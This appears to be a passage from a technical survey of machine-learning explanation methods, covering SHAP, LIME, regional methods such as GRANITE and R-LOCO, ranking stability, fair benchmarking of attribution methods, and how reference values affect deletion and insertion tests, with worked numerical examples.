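Bhattacharjee and colleagues produced the failure in the ring example by choosing the model's outputs outside the data, so the example doesn't show how often this failure occurs. Lundberg and colleagues report that averaging local SHAP values made it easier to detect the features a label truly depends on. The two results are compatible, because a method can select features well on typical data and still have no guarantee.

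### Reading a global ranking as the reason for one decision

The opposite error is to explain one person's result with a global ranking. Suppose a bank's model predicts the probability of repayment. Income raises or lowers the prediction by 0.10, each for half of applicants, and a past bankruptcy, which 2% of applicants have, lowers it by 0.40. Income has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.10. Bankruptcy has a SHAP value of about −0.39 for applicants who have one and 0.01 for everyone else, so its mean absolute value is only 0.016 and it ranks below income globally.

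The global chart therefore shows income as about six times as important as bankruptcy. Averaging squares reduces the ratio to about three, but income still ranks first. However, an applicant with a high income and a past bankruptcy lost 0.39 because of the bankruptcy and gained 0.10 from her income. If the bank told her that income was the main factor, it would be wrong about both the size and the direction of income's effect.

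Lundberg and colleagues found the same pattern in a model of mortality risk for 14,407 people. Some medical measurements had low average scores but very large effects for a few individuals, and these rare effects always raised the predicted risk. They recommend plotting every person's score as a dot instead of showing only the average.

For the same reason, two methods can give the same global ranking but conflicting explanations of individual predictions. Let f = 2X₁ + X₂ again, but with both features uniform between −1 and 1. SHAP gives average absolute scores of 1 and 0.5, and the model's slopes are 2 and 1, so both methods rank X₁ first. At the input (−0.1, 1), however, the SHAP values are −0.2 and 1 while the slopes are still 2 and 1, so the methods differ on which feature matters more and on the sign of X₁'s score.

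*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) supports its claim of strong overall agreement with SHAP partly by correlating global rankings. Such correlations are useful evidence of how two methods behave on average, but testing individual explanations requires comparing the scores row by row.

### Importance scores and effect curves

An effect curve shows how the output changes with one feature's value, whereas an importance score is a single number. A partial dependence plot averages the output over the other features, and an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve holds them at one row's values. For f = 2X₁ + X₂, the partial dependence plot of X₁ is the line 2x₁, and the ICE curve for a row with x₂ = 1 is 2x₁ + 1. Bank Underground's *Explainability in machine learning* (2026) contrasts averaged curves with permutation importance, which measures a loss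 in accuracy. The two can appear to conflict, because a feature with a flat average curve may still be essential to the model.

### Splitting the data until explanations agree

Herbinger and colleagues illustrate this with the model

f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄

X₁ has a standard normal distribution, and X₂ and X₃ are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. X₄ is normally distributed with mean X₃, so X₃ and X₄ are correlated.

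When X₂ is unknown, the effect of X₁ is 3x₁ half the time and −3x₁ the other half, which averages to 0, so the partial dependence plot of X₁ is flat. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, X₁ scores 0 when it is added alone, its leave-one-out score is 3 and its Shapley value is 1.5. If we explain only the rows with X₂ = 1, the first term becomes 3X₁ and all three scores are 3x₁, which is 3 at this point. Among the rows with X₂ = −1, all three are −3x₁.

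Splitting on X₃ also resolves a disagreement between marginal and conditional removal. Adding X₄ alone at x₄ = 1 gives a score of 2 with marginal removal. Conditional removal gives 2.76, because X₃ is more likely to be 1 when X₄ is high, and its expected value is then 0.76. Among the rows with X₃ = 1, the two methods agree.

The agreement has a drawback, because scores within a region compare a row only with others in that region, not with the whole dataset. In the region X₃ = 1, for example, the average of X₄ is 1, so the score at x₄ = 1 is 0 with either kind of removal. X₂ also scores 0 in the region X₂ = 1, where it never varies, although it determines the sign of X₁'s effect. A regional explanation is therefore incomplete without the rule that defines the region.

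GRANITE, Herbinger and colleagues' method, finds such regions by growing a small decision tree. At each step it tries several cut points for each feature, computes both explanations on each side, and keeps the split that leaves the least disagreement between them. It stops at a chosen depth or when the regions become too small, then undoes splits that barely reduced the disagreement. To save model runs, it stores the outputs for many pairings of rows. The memory needed grows with the square of the number of rows, so the experiments explained only 1,000 rows.

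One test of GRANITE used hourly bicycle rentals from 2011 and 2012, with ten features of the time and weather. Splitting the data into regions, mainly by whether it was a working day, separated two patterns that the average curve had mixed. Rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. The ranking of features also differed between regions. After the early morning, temperature mattered more than the year on non-working days but less on working days.

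The next table gives the percentage of the original disagreement that remained after one and three levels of splitting. The ranges cover boosted trees, a neural network and a random forest.

| Explanations compared | One level | Three levels |
|---|---|---|
| ICE curves and partial dependence | 26–30 | 3–4 |
| Permutation importance and the loss-based score of a feature alone | 36–42 | 3–6 |
| Conditional and marginal effect curves | 36–37 | 11–16 |
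| Conditional and ordinary permutation importance | 21–26 | 2–5 |

The tree chooses its splits to reduce this quantity, so a reduction was expected. Herbinger and colleagues learned the regions on training data and measured the reduction on test data, so it isn't merely overfitting. Three levels of splits can produce eight regions, each with its own explanation, and smooth interactions may require more regions. A developer has to decide whether eight consistent explanations are more useful than one that needs a caveat.

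### Grouping rows by what the model needs

Amoukou and Brunel form regions for a different purpose. Their method, R-LOCO, looks for groups of rows whose predictions rely on the same features:

1. Train a model on all the features, and another without each feature in turn.
2. For each row, record how much its error rises without each feature.
3. Group the rows that have similar lists of changes.
4. Average the changes in each group, and use these averages as the scores of every row in it.

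A new input gets the scores of the group whose rows are closest to it on the original features. The scores are loss-based, so they require labels, but the model's own outputs can replace the labels.

In the earlier example with six features, the output is X₁ + X₂ when X₆ ≤ 0 and X₃ + X₄ otherwise. R-LOCO's ideal scores for the first group are ⅓ each for X₁, X₂ and X₆ and 0 for the rest. For the second group, X₃ and X₄ replace X₁ and X₂. The lists of changes separate the groups more clearly than the inputs do, because only X₆ distinguishes the groups in the inputs and the other five features add noise.

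Amoukou and Brunel tested the method on this model and two harder ones. The table shows the percentage of each method's top-ranked features that the model used for the input being explained, excluding the features that determine which formula applies. The last row shows the result expected from ranking the remaining features at random.

| Method | Linear terms | Nonlinear terms | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
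| R-LOCO | 97 | 86 | 67 |
| R-LOCO given the true regions | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| R-LOCO with groups based on inputs | 89 | 74 | 65 |
| LOCO over the whole dataset | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| LIME | 53 | 43 | 44 |
| Shapley values | 41 | 30 | 44 |
| Random order | 40 | 33 | 50 |

The first three rows are good evidence that R-LOCO works when it finds the right regions, and that finding them becomes harder with interactions. The comparison with Shapley values is less convincing, because their 41% is no better than a random order and, as noted earlier, is hard to reconcile with the Shapley formula.

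R-LOCO can also fail to find the regions. If the output is X₂ when X₁ is positive and −X₂ when it is negative, removing either feature raises the squared error by X₂², whatever the sign of X₁. R-LOCO therefore can't distinguish the inputs (1, 0.5) and (−1, 0.5), although their outputs are 0.5 and −0.5. Amoukou and Brunel suggest adding the signed changes in output to the lists, which separates the two cases.

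A test on diabetes and California housing data replaced the highest- and lowest-ranked features with zeros and measured the change in predictive performance. R-LOCO did best on the diabetes data. On the housing data, it did best for the top three features, after which a rival regional method was slightly ahead. Grouping rows by their SHAP values was no better than using ordinary SHAP. Part of R-LOCO's advantage may arise because it and the test both measure loss, while SHAP measures output.

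R-LOCO also gives everyone in a group the same scores. That may suit a bank that wants to describe types of customer, but an applicant it refused would receive scores averaged over people whose circumstances may differ from hers.

### Stability across retrained models

A global ranking can change when the developer retrains the model, even on the same data. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) found unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Much of their evidence comes from experiments that change both the random seed and the test rows. When they trained 50 models on the same data and kept the test rows fixed, the proportion of unstable feature pairs fell from 37% to 23%, so retraining alone still reordered many pairs.

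They also argue that local scores are at least as unstable as global ones. Let φ(f, x) be a feature's SHAP value for model f and input x. The variance of an average cannot exceed the average of the variances, so

Var_f(E_x|φ(f, x)|) ≤ E_x[Var_f(|φ(f, x)|)]

The left side is the variance of the global score across retrained models, and the right side is the average variance of the local scores. If the scores of 100 applicants vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the scores all rise and fall together, the average also has a standard deviation of 1.

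This step is sound, but Caraker and colleagues then conclude that local rankings reverse at least as often as global ones. That requires the gap between two features' scores to be the same locally and globally. Suppose income scores 10 and missed payments 0 for half the applicants, the reverse is true for the other half, and these scores vary slightly with each retraining. The global scores are nearly tied at 5, so their order may change with each new model, but no applicant's ranking changes. Local rankings can be stable or unstable whether or not the global ranking is stable.

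To find unsettled pairs, Caraker and colleagues train M models and compute

Z = |average difference in score| / (standard deviation of the difference / √M)

A Z below 1.96 means that the average difference could be due to chance. Suppose 25 models give an average difference of 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.08. Then Z = 2.5, which is high enough to establish the order of the averages. Caraker and colleagues treat such a pair as stable, with a reversal rate of around 2.5% at most. But by their own formula, the chance that one retrained model reverses the order depends on 0.04/0.08 = 0.5 and is about 31%. In their data, pairs with a ratio between 0.5 and 1 reversed 23% of the time. A significant Z therefore supports a ranking averaged over many models, which is what they recommend reporting, but not the ranking from any single model. The averaged ranking also doesn't explain why the one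 model the bank used turned an applicant down.

### Testing whether a ranking is settled

Even for a fixed model, the scores contain sampling error. Goldwasser and Hooker provide tests for whether this error could have changed the top ranks, for both local and global scores. The tests assume that the estimates are unbiased, independent and roughly normal. The first test checks whether the top-ranked feature scores higher than all the others, then whether the second-ranked feature scores higher than all those below it, and so on, stopping at the first failure.

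Suppose missed payments score 0.50, income 0.44 and account age 0.42, each with a standard error of 0.02. The test gives p ≈ 0.03 for missed payments against income, so missed payments rank first at the 5% level. It gives p ≈ 0.48 for income against account age, which is too weak to decide second place. A related test checks which features belong in the top K without ordering them. It would not confirm a top two here, because either income or account age could be second.

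A developer could keep sampling until the ranks settle, but repeating an ordinary test after every batch produces too many false positives. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore adapt a sequential test that allows for repeated checks. More samples reduce the error in explaining one model, but they don't reduce the differences between retrained models. A bank that retrains every month and wants to publish a lasting ranking has to check both.

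## Choosing competing methods and matching their settings

Anyone proposing a new explanation method should compare it mainly with existing methods that explain the same behaviour of the same model and differ from it only in the part that is new. To explain the same behaviour, the methods must all be local or all be global, and must all track the model's output or all track its loss.

Suppose a researcher invents a new way to remove features, combines it with Shapley values and compares the result with occlusion. She tests both on the earlier function max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), where either feature is enough for an output of 1. Occlusion gives both features 0 and her method gives both 0.5. The improvement comes from the Shapley values, which also give 0.5 each when the removed features are set to zero. Comparing only with occlusion makes her removal method seem to detect redundant evidence. She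 would have seen the real cause if she had also compared her method with Shapley values that set removed features to zero.

If a method changes two parts at once, the researcher needs to compare four versions: one with both old parts, two with one new part each, and one with both new parts. Covert and colleagues used this design on a larger scale, combining removal methods, behaviours and summaries in more than 60 ways. In the census experiment described earlier, this let them trace the unusual scores to particular removal methods, which they could not have done by comparing only occlusion with SHAP.

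An audit of Amazon's product rankings shows why the methods should also explain the same model. Outsiders can't run Amazon's system on new inputs, so journalists at The Markup trained a model to mimic it, using results from the website, and explained the mimic with SHAP. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with five mimics, whose test accuracies ranged from 0.69 to 0.72. In all five, the most important feature was whether the brand was Amazon's own, but the order of the other features depended on the mimic. Two researchers who applied the same method to different mimics could therefore get different explanations.

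Strict matching can produce versions of a method that nobody uses. A bank choosing between two software packages wants to know how they perform as supplied, so it is worth comparing them that way too. That comparison helps the bank choose a package, but it doesn't show which idea made that package better.

Methods with the same label may not match, because papers can define the label differently. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh et al., 2019) uses "local" and "global" for two ways of explaining a single input, both of which are local in this report's terminology. Its local scores measure the effect of tiny changes, and its global scores measure the effect of moving a feature from a reference value to its value in that input.

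### Comparison methods for each kind of explanation

The table suggests comparison methods for each kind of new method. It also lists a simple method that needs little computation and a *control explanation*, which uses no information about the model.

| New method | Main comparison methods | Simple method | Control explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, output, tables | KernelSHAP; LIME | Leave-one-out score | Random scores |
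| Local, output, images | RISE; KernelSHAP on the same regions | Occlusion | Map that highlights the centre of every image |
| Local, finds features that predict the output | L2X; REAL-X; conditional Shapley values | The same global top features for every input | Random set of the same size |
| Local, loss | LossSHAP; CXPlain | Change in loss without one feature | Random scores |
| Global, output | Shapley effects; mean absolute SHAP | Mean squared change in output without one feature | Random ranking |
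| Global, loss, fixed model | SAGE; conditional permutation | Permutation importance | Features ranked by correlation with the label |
| Global, loss, retrained models | Shapley values over retrained models | LOCO with one retraining per feature | Features ranked by correlation with the label |
| Regional | GRANITE or R-LOCO, whichever explains the same behaviour | One explanation for the whole dataset | Random regions of the same sizes |

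Each comparison method should remove features the same way the new method does, unless feature removal is what the comparison is testing. For example, a new method that uses conditional removal should be compared with conditional Shapley values, because ordinary KernelSHAP uses marginal removal.

Comparing against a simple method shows whether the extra computation is worthwhile. Permutation importance nearly matched SAGE in the feature-subset test described earlier, so a new global method whose only advantage over SAGE was speed would still need to improve on permutation importance, which requires only a few shuffles of each feature.

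A random ranking shows what score chance alone produces. The researcher should draw many random rankings and report their spread, because a single one can score well by luck. She should also include a control that exploits regularities in the data. For example, photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a map that highlights the centre of every image may agree well with human outlines of the objects. If a new method does no better than this map, its agreement with the outlines is not evidence that it reveals anything about the classifier.

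### Other settings to match

Methods that explain the same output can measure it on different scales. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.90, which rises to 0.99 without feature A and falls to 0.70 without feature B. On the probability scale, the leave-one-out scores are −0.09 for A and 0.20 for B, so B ranks first by absolute value. In log-odds, the scores are −2.40 and 1.35, so A ranks first. Two packages can therefore produce opposite rankings from identical model outputs if one explains probabilities and the other explains log-odds.

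Both methods also have to score the same features. If one scores 196 image patches and the other scores 50,000 pixels, adding up the pixels' Shapley values within a patch doesn't generally give the patch's Shapley value. Running both methods on the same patches is safer. Herbinger and colleagues similarly treat scores for single features and scores for groups as different kinds of explanation, so a difference between the two doesn't count as a disagreement. Both methods should also use the same reference value or background rows.

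The number of model calls affects accuracy, so a comparison at default settings can favour whichever package has the larger default. Plotting each method's result against the number of calls instead shows whether a method is still worse with many calls or only needs more of them. For methods that train an explainer in advance, a comparison should list the calls and time for training separately, because the average calls and time per explanation depend on how many explanations the user needs.

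Tuning can make a method look better by chance. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings of her method that are all equally good, and the test score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. On average, the best of the 20 will appear about 0.019 better than the typical one. A comparison method run only once with default settings doesn't get this advantage. Both methods should get the same number of tuning attempts, on data separate from the final test.

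The sign of a score can change a feature's rank. For the model 2X₁ + X₂ with label 2X₁, SAGE gives X₂ a score of −1 because it hurts accuracy, and would give a third feature that the model ignores a score of 0. X₂ ranks above the ignored feature by absolute value but last by signed value. A test of which features help accuracy needs the signed ranking, and a test of which features the model uses needs the absolute one. The researcher should choose the ranking rule for all methods before seeing the results.

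### How often popular methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, examined what happens when people compare popular methods without matching their settings. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Twenty-four of the 25 thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable, so these data scientists looked at the top features, their order and their signs.

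The study turned these answers into six measures. The last column of the table gives the expected value for the top five of seven features when two rankings and their signs are random.

| Measure | What it counts | Chance value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top features that appear in both lists | 0.71 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same position | 0.14 |
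| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 0.36 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and the same sign | 0.07 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order | 0.50 |

Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of the seven features in COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. They observed somewhat higher values for feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than for the other measures. Chance agreement accounts for at least part of this, since two lists of five from seven must share at least three features. A feature agreement of 0.7 would be no better than expected from a random ranking, which is easy to miss without a control explanation.

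"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on four datasets of tables, text and images. On the tables, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. This pattern is expected from the analysis by Han and colleagues, because the first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions relative to a reference. Much of the disagreement among the gradient-based methods therefore arises because they measure different things.

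On images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. LIME and KernelSHAP scored superpixels, whereas the gradient-based methods scored individual pixels, so the two comparisons differ in feature size as well as method. Krishna and colleagues suggest that feature size may affect disagreement. Scoring the gradient-based methods on the same superpixels would test this.

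Sarpong and Commey summarise the study as finding a median rank correlation below 0.5. The study's main text reports each pair of methods separately, which is more useful because a median over all pairs mixes pairs that measure the same thing with pairs that don't.

Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements in which it appeared and gradient × input in 7.0%. A common reason was the theory behind a method or its publication date, rather than anything in the explanations shown. Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, 12 (86%) described an arbitrary rule for resolving them or no way of resolving them.

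### Variation between runs of the same method

A difference between two methods' scores isn't meaningful if it is smaller than the amount each method's scores vary between runs. For SHAP, some of this variation comes from which background rows are sampled to supply values for missing features. For example, if the model is 2X₁ + X₂ and each feature is +1 or −1 with equal chance, the SHAP value of X₁ at (1, 1) is 2(1 − m), where m is the average of X₁ in the background rows. With 100 rows, m has a standard error of 0.1, so the SHAP value has a standard error of 0.2, even if the software averages over every set of features.

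Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured this variation on four tabular datasets. They used 100 background rows, a size common in SHAP's tutorials, and repeated each explanation with five random seeds. In one example, two runs explaining the same model's confident refusal of a loan shared none of their top three features. The dataset has 16 features, so two random rankings would also share none of their top three about half the time. Beyond this example, the study found substantial changes in the top-ranked features between runs across datasets and models, including for confident predictions.

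Hwang and colleagues also compared this variation with the effect of retraining the model. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the two datasets with fewer than 1,000 rows, while rerunning SHAP caused more on the two with about 45,000. A stable model therefore doesn't guarantee stable explanations, even with a large dataset.

How stable SHAP appears depends on the measure used. The distance between two lists of scores can be small even when the top features change places, because small changes can reorder features with similar scores. Krishna and colleagues used this kind of distance to choose their sample sizes, so some of the rank disagreement they found may be sampling noise. For KernelSHAP on COMPAS, none of that noise comes from the choice of feature sets, because they ran all 128.

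Repeated runs also provide a noise floor for comparing two methods, A and B. If the runs are independent, then on average

squared distance between the true scores of A and B = D(A, B) − ½[D(A, A′) + D(B, B′)]

Here D(A, B) is the average squared distance between a run of A and a run of B, D(A, A′) is the average between two runs of A, and D(B, B′) is the same for B. If D(A, B) is 0.05, D(A, A′) is 0.02 and D(B, B′) is 0.04, subtracting the average of the last two, 0.03, leaves 0.02, so 60% of the apparent disagreement was noise. This formula doesn't apply to rankings, but the researcher can still check whether A and B share fewer top features than two runs of A do.

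A method can also be stable without being accurate. Hwang and colleagues found that replacing SHAP's background rows with a few typical rows from K-means clustering made the scores more consistent between runs, but the scores could differ sharply from those based on the full training data. CTE, which selects a representative sample of real rows, made the sizes of the scores differ less but left the rankings about as unstable as random sampling did. Measuring the noise floor should therefore include checking the scores against those from a much larger background. This takes a lot of computation. A single run over 9,000 test cases with 100 background rows took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

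### When a disagreement is informative

Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two methods reveals something about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, a reference, a path (for methods such as integrated gradients) and a distribution of altered inputs. Otherwise, in their view, the disagreement reflects those choices. They propose the following protocol:

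1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features.
2. Compare their value functions and reference values.
3. Measure each method's sampling error against a run with a larger budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the methods match on all of these.

The protocol prevents false alarms, but the principle behind it is too strong. When methods differ in one known choice, a disagreement between them shows how that choice matters for the model or the data. In the earlier two-feature example, we saw how a gap between output-based and loss-based scores can reveal a model's mistake. Similarly, if marginal and conditional removal give different scores, the features must depend on one another in a way that matters for the model's output. A disagreement is uninformative only when several choices differ at once.

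Sarpong and Commey also propose a checklist for studies that report local scores:

1. The model, its training and the exact output explained.
2. What counts as a feature, and any grouping or rescaling before display.
3. The reference value or distribution.
4. The value function, or the distribution of altered inputs.
5. The path, or the way the method samples sets of features.
6. The axioms that the method satisfies and those it doesn't.
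7. The number of samples, the random seeds and the uncertainty.
8. Whether the scores change when the model's weights or the training labels are randomised.
9. At least one measure of faithfulness to the model and one of stability.
10. Known ways in which the method fails in this setting.

The eighth item, randomising the model, complements control explanations such as a random ranking, which by design contains no information about the model. Randomising the model checks whether the method's own scores contain any. If a heatmap looks the same after the weights are randomised, it can't be describing what the classifier learned.

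The checklist lets a reader detect a mismatch between two studies, but a study can report all ten items and still compare methods unfairly. For example, it could report that one method had 5,000 model calls and careful tuning while the other had 500 calls and default settings. A comparison therefore needs an extra entry listing each setting side by side for every method and explaining any differences.

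### Comparing methods of different kinds

Local and global methods, or output-based and loss-based ones, can be compared fairly on the same downstream task. Suppose a bank wants to reduce the 30 columns in its loan data to ten. It can rank the columns with SHAP, SAGE and LOCO, retrain the same kind of model on each method's top ten, and compare the models' accuracy on new loans. The result shows which ranking is most useful for this purpose, even if the scores measure different things.

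Each method first has to produce a ranking. To get one from local scores, the researcher averages the absolute or squared values of output-based scores and the signed values of loss-based ones. She can try several conversions for each method, but she should choose among them using validation data and try the same number for every method. She must also compute the scores without the loans used for the final test.

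Other outside tasks need other conversions. For example, to compare methods for detecting faults in a hospital's data, one could turn each method's score into an alarm, set all the alarms to the same false positive rate, and measure how soon each detects a swapped label.

A global score can't become a local explanation this way, because it contains no information about the individual input. Lundberg and colleagues still tested global methods as local explanations, giving every row the same scores, and these methods did worse. In the earlier bankruptcy example, the global ranking puts income first for everyone. If a test removes each applicant's top-ranked feature, the output changes by 0.10 on average under the global ranking and by about 0.106 under the local one. The difference comes entirely from the 2% of applicants with a past bankruptcy, whose output changes by 0.39 under the local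 ranking instead of 0.10.

Such a test measures how much individual explanations add to a single global ranking, and here they add little on average but a lot for a few people. It isn't evidence that the global method is bad at its own task. A paper on a new local method can use a global ranking as a simple baseline, but the main comparison should be with other local methods.

### A recent comparison based on human annotations

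Rule of Thumb, the method that Rawal and colleagues propose, scores a feature by how much its value helps to predict the model's output. It fits one additive model to the recorded outputs f(x) for the whole dataset, while randomly hiding features:

minimise Σ_S p^|S| (1 − p)^(d−|S|) Σ_x ℓ(f(x), F(Σ_{j∈S} g_j(x_j) + G))

Here |S| is the number of features in S, p is the probability of keeping each one, G is a constant, and F converts the sum to a probability if necessary. The score of feature j for input x is g_j(x_j). This is the surrogate training procedure described earlier, with the surrogate restricted to a sum of one term per feature.

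The scores therefore resemble those from conditional removal. For f = 2X₁ with X₂ a copy of X₁, squared error gives both features a score of 2/(1 + p) at (1, 1), or about 1.33 if p = ½. The Shapley values are (1, 1) with conditional removal and (2, 0) with marginal removal. Comparing the new method with ordinary SHAP would mix the effect of the method with that of a different kind of removal.

Rawal and colleagues tested the method on a language model that predicts the outcomes of appeals in Indian courts. Law students had marked the passages they thought explained each judgment. The table shows how well each method's scores separated marked from unmarked passages (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) and how many model calls the method made for 101 cases at the settings used.

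| Method | Agreement with annotations | Model calls for 101 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of Thumb | 0.77 | 401 recorded predictions on other cases |
| SHAP | 0.74 | 50,500 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 | Uses gradients |
| LIME | 0.62 | 505,000 |
| Random scores | 0.47 | None |

The comparison used the same model, cases and annotations for every method, and reversed the sign of all scores when the model rejected the appeal. But the methods differed in how they removed text and in how many calls they made to the model. LIME made ten times as many calls as SHAP, so the difference in calls is unlikely to explain its lower score. A more likely cause is that LIME treats text as a bag of words by default, deleting every occurrence of a word together. The word "payment" then gets the same score in a summary of the facts as in the court's reasoning, which makes it harder to tell passages apart.

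Rule of Thumb also had the advantage of representing each word by numbers taken from inside the model it was explaining, while SHAP and LIME used only the model's inputs and outputs. In a separate test on film reviews, it used another model's representations and scored 0.72, against 0.50 for random scores. It can therefore work without access to the explained model's internals, but the test included no competing methods. Rawal and colleagues considered it infeasible to run LIME and SHAP on 1,600 reviews through a paid service. Running SHAP on a random 20 of them would have taken about 10,000 calls and provided at least a rough comparison.

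The gap of 0.03 between Rule of Thumb and SHAP is too small to show which method is better. Random scores, which should average about 0.5, differed from that value by the same amount. On a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, the two methods scored 0.77 and 0.76. Since both explained the same 101 cases, comparing their scores case by case would show whether the gap exceeds the noise. A control that gives later passages higher scores would also help, because courts often state their reasons near the end.

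Even a clear win would show only that a method agrees with law students, not that it is faithful to the model. Suppose the model predicts outcomes from the name of the court. A faithful explanation would highlight the name and score badly, while a method that ignored the model and marked legal reasoning would score well. Rawal and colleagues acknowledge that matching the students' judgment doesn't necessarily make an explanation better. They also dropped the cases that the model got wrong, since the annotations explain the true outcome. This makes the comparison more sensible, but a model can still predict correctly from text that no lawyer would mark. Tests on models whose basis for prediction is already known avoid this problem.

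Their test on diabetes data also judges SHAP and LIME by a feature's correlation with the label, which neither method is meant to measure. They altered the data so that age was uncorrelated with diabetes, then faulted both methods for giving age some importance. But an accurate model may need a feature that is uncorrelated with the label. For example, if column A is the label plus noise and column B is the same noise, then A − B recovers the label exactly. B is uncorrelated with the label, but a model without it would make errors. SHAP and LIME describe what the model does with its inputs, so a non-zero score for age may be correct.

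Rawal and colleagues call Rule of Thumb the only local method that defines importance by how well features predict the model's output, but L2X also looks for the features that best predict the output for each input. L2X selects features instead of giving each a signed score. Conditional Shapley values from a surrogate model do give signed scores, and training the surrogate requires only recorded inputs and outputs. Like Rule of Thumb, they can therefore be used to audit a system that outsiders can't query. They would be the closest comparison method, because they would differ from Rule of Thumb mainly in the additive restriction and the summary.

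Any comparison of speed should also include L2X and CXPlain. On an ordinary computer, the first Rule of Thumb explanation of a court case took 1,160 seconds and each further one took less than 0.1 milliseconds, while SHAP averaged 1,320 seconds per case. Rule of Thumb saves time for anyone who needs many explanations because it trains once and reuses the result. L2X and CXPlain do this too, so a comparison with SHAP alone can't show whether Rule of Thumb is faster than other methods that train in advance.

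## Reference values in the tests that score explanations

Researchers also score explanations by changing the input and running the model again, because agreement with human annotations can't show that an explanation is faithful to the model. These tests remove features, as many explanation methods do, so they also need reference values to replace them.

### The deletion and insertion tests

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests, deletion and insertion, in the paper that introduced RISE. The deletion test works as follows:

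1. Use the explanation to rank the features from most to least important.
2. Run the model on the intact input and record the output.
3. Replace the top-ranked feature with its reference value and run the model again. Then replace the next feature as well, and continue until none of the original values remain.
4. Plot the output against the share of features replaced, and calculate the area under the curve.

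A small area is good because it means the output fell soon after the test removed the features the explanation ranked highest. The insertion test starts from an input made entirely of reference values and restores the original features in the same order. In this test a large area is good, because the output should rise early. According to *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022), the original deletion test replaced pixels with a constant, such as black or an average colour, while the insertion test started from a blurred copy of the image.

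The area under each curve can hide differences between the curves. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) applied pixel-flipping, an earlier form of the deletion test, to three methods. With integrated gradients, the output fell fastest at first, but the decline then stalled, so the method's rank depends on how many pixels the test removes.

A small area is also the wrong goal when the important features lower the output. For the refused loan applicant, replacing missed payments first gives outputs of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.70, while replacing income first gives 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70. Missed payments lowered her output more, so replacing them first is the better order, even though it gives the larger area. A developer can avoid this confusion by explaining and testing the probability of default instead.

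### How the reference picks the winner

Let f = x₁ + 3x₂. The input (5, 1) gives an output of 8. The table shows the deletion test with two reference values. We calculate the area by joining the outputs with straight lines and counting each removal as one unit of width. For example, the outputs 8, 3 and 0 give an area of (8 + 3)/2 + (3 + 0)/2 = 7.

| Reference | Effects of x₁ and x₂ | Outputs, x₁ first | Area, x₁ first | Outputs, x₂ first | Area, x₂ first |
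|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5 and 3 | 8, 3, 0 | 7 | 8, 5, 0 | 9 |
| (4, 0) | 1 and 3 | 8, 7, 4 | 13 | 8, 5, 4 | 11 |

Deleting x₁ first scores better with the reference (0, 0), and deleting x₂ first scores better with (4, 0). If two developers both use occlusion, one with each reference, each will outscore the other on the test that uses his reference. Both will have correctly measured the effects relative to the reference they chose.

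For a model that adds up separate effects, no order can score better than the one given by occlusion with the test's own reference value, because that order always removes the largest remaining effect first. RISE blackens pixels, so a deletion test that fills pixels with black is likely to favour it. Han and colleagues found this pattern when they altered inputs in different ways.

Using the same reference value in the method and the test can still be appropriate. If a bank wants to explain how an applicant's differences from the average customer affect the model's output, both should use the average customer as the reference. A good result then shows that the method measures those effects well, but not that the average customer was the right reference.

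### Eleven ways to fill an image

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, examined how much the reference matters for a real image classifier. They tested over 15 explanation methods on ResNet50, a convolutional network, with more than 2,000 photographs from the ImageNet collection. Their 11 ways of filling removed pixels were:

- zeros, a random colour, or the average or median colour of the dataset
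- the average colour of the image itself
- uniform or Gaussian noise
- pixels shuffled across the whole image or within a small area
- scrambled magnitudes or phases of the image's spatial frequencies

The ranking of the methods changed with the fill under deletion but was much more stable under insertion, which was measured with all 11 fills on 14,000 explanations. However, about 80% of the insertion score came from off-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images close to real ones.

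This difference arises because the two curves start from different images. An insertion curve starts with an image made entirely of the fill, and a good explanation raises the output while most of the photograph is still missing. A deletion curve starts with the real photograph and gains most of its area before the output falls. Insertion's stable rankings may therefore show only which methods most quickly turn a strange image into one the network can recognise. The insertion rankings were also less stable on a vision transformer.

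*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because the images altered in that test stay closer to the original. It also notes that deletion favours sharp maps and insertion favours spread-out ones, which it gives as the reason RISE did best on insertion while the paper's own method did best on deletion. A researcher who reports only one test can therefore favour a method even before choosing a reference value.

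Picard and colleagues propose that a fill should remove information and keep the altered image close to the training data. They measured the first by how far the network's class scores fell, and the second by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. None of the existing fills met both requirements, and those that removed more information produced images farther from the training data. Most of the fills they checked also weren't neutral, because ResNet50 confidently predicted a class when given an image made entirely of the fill.

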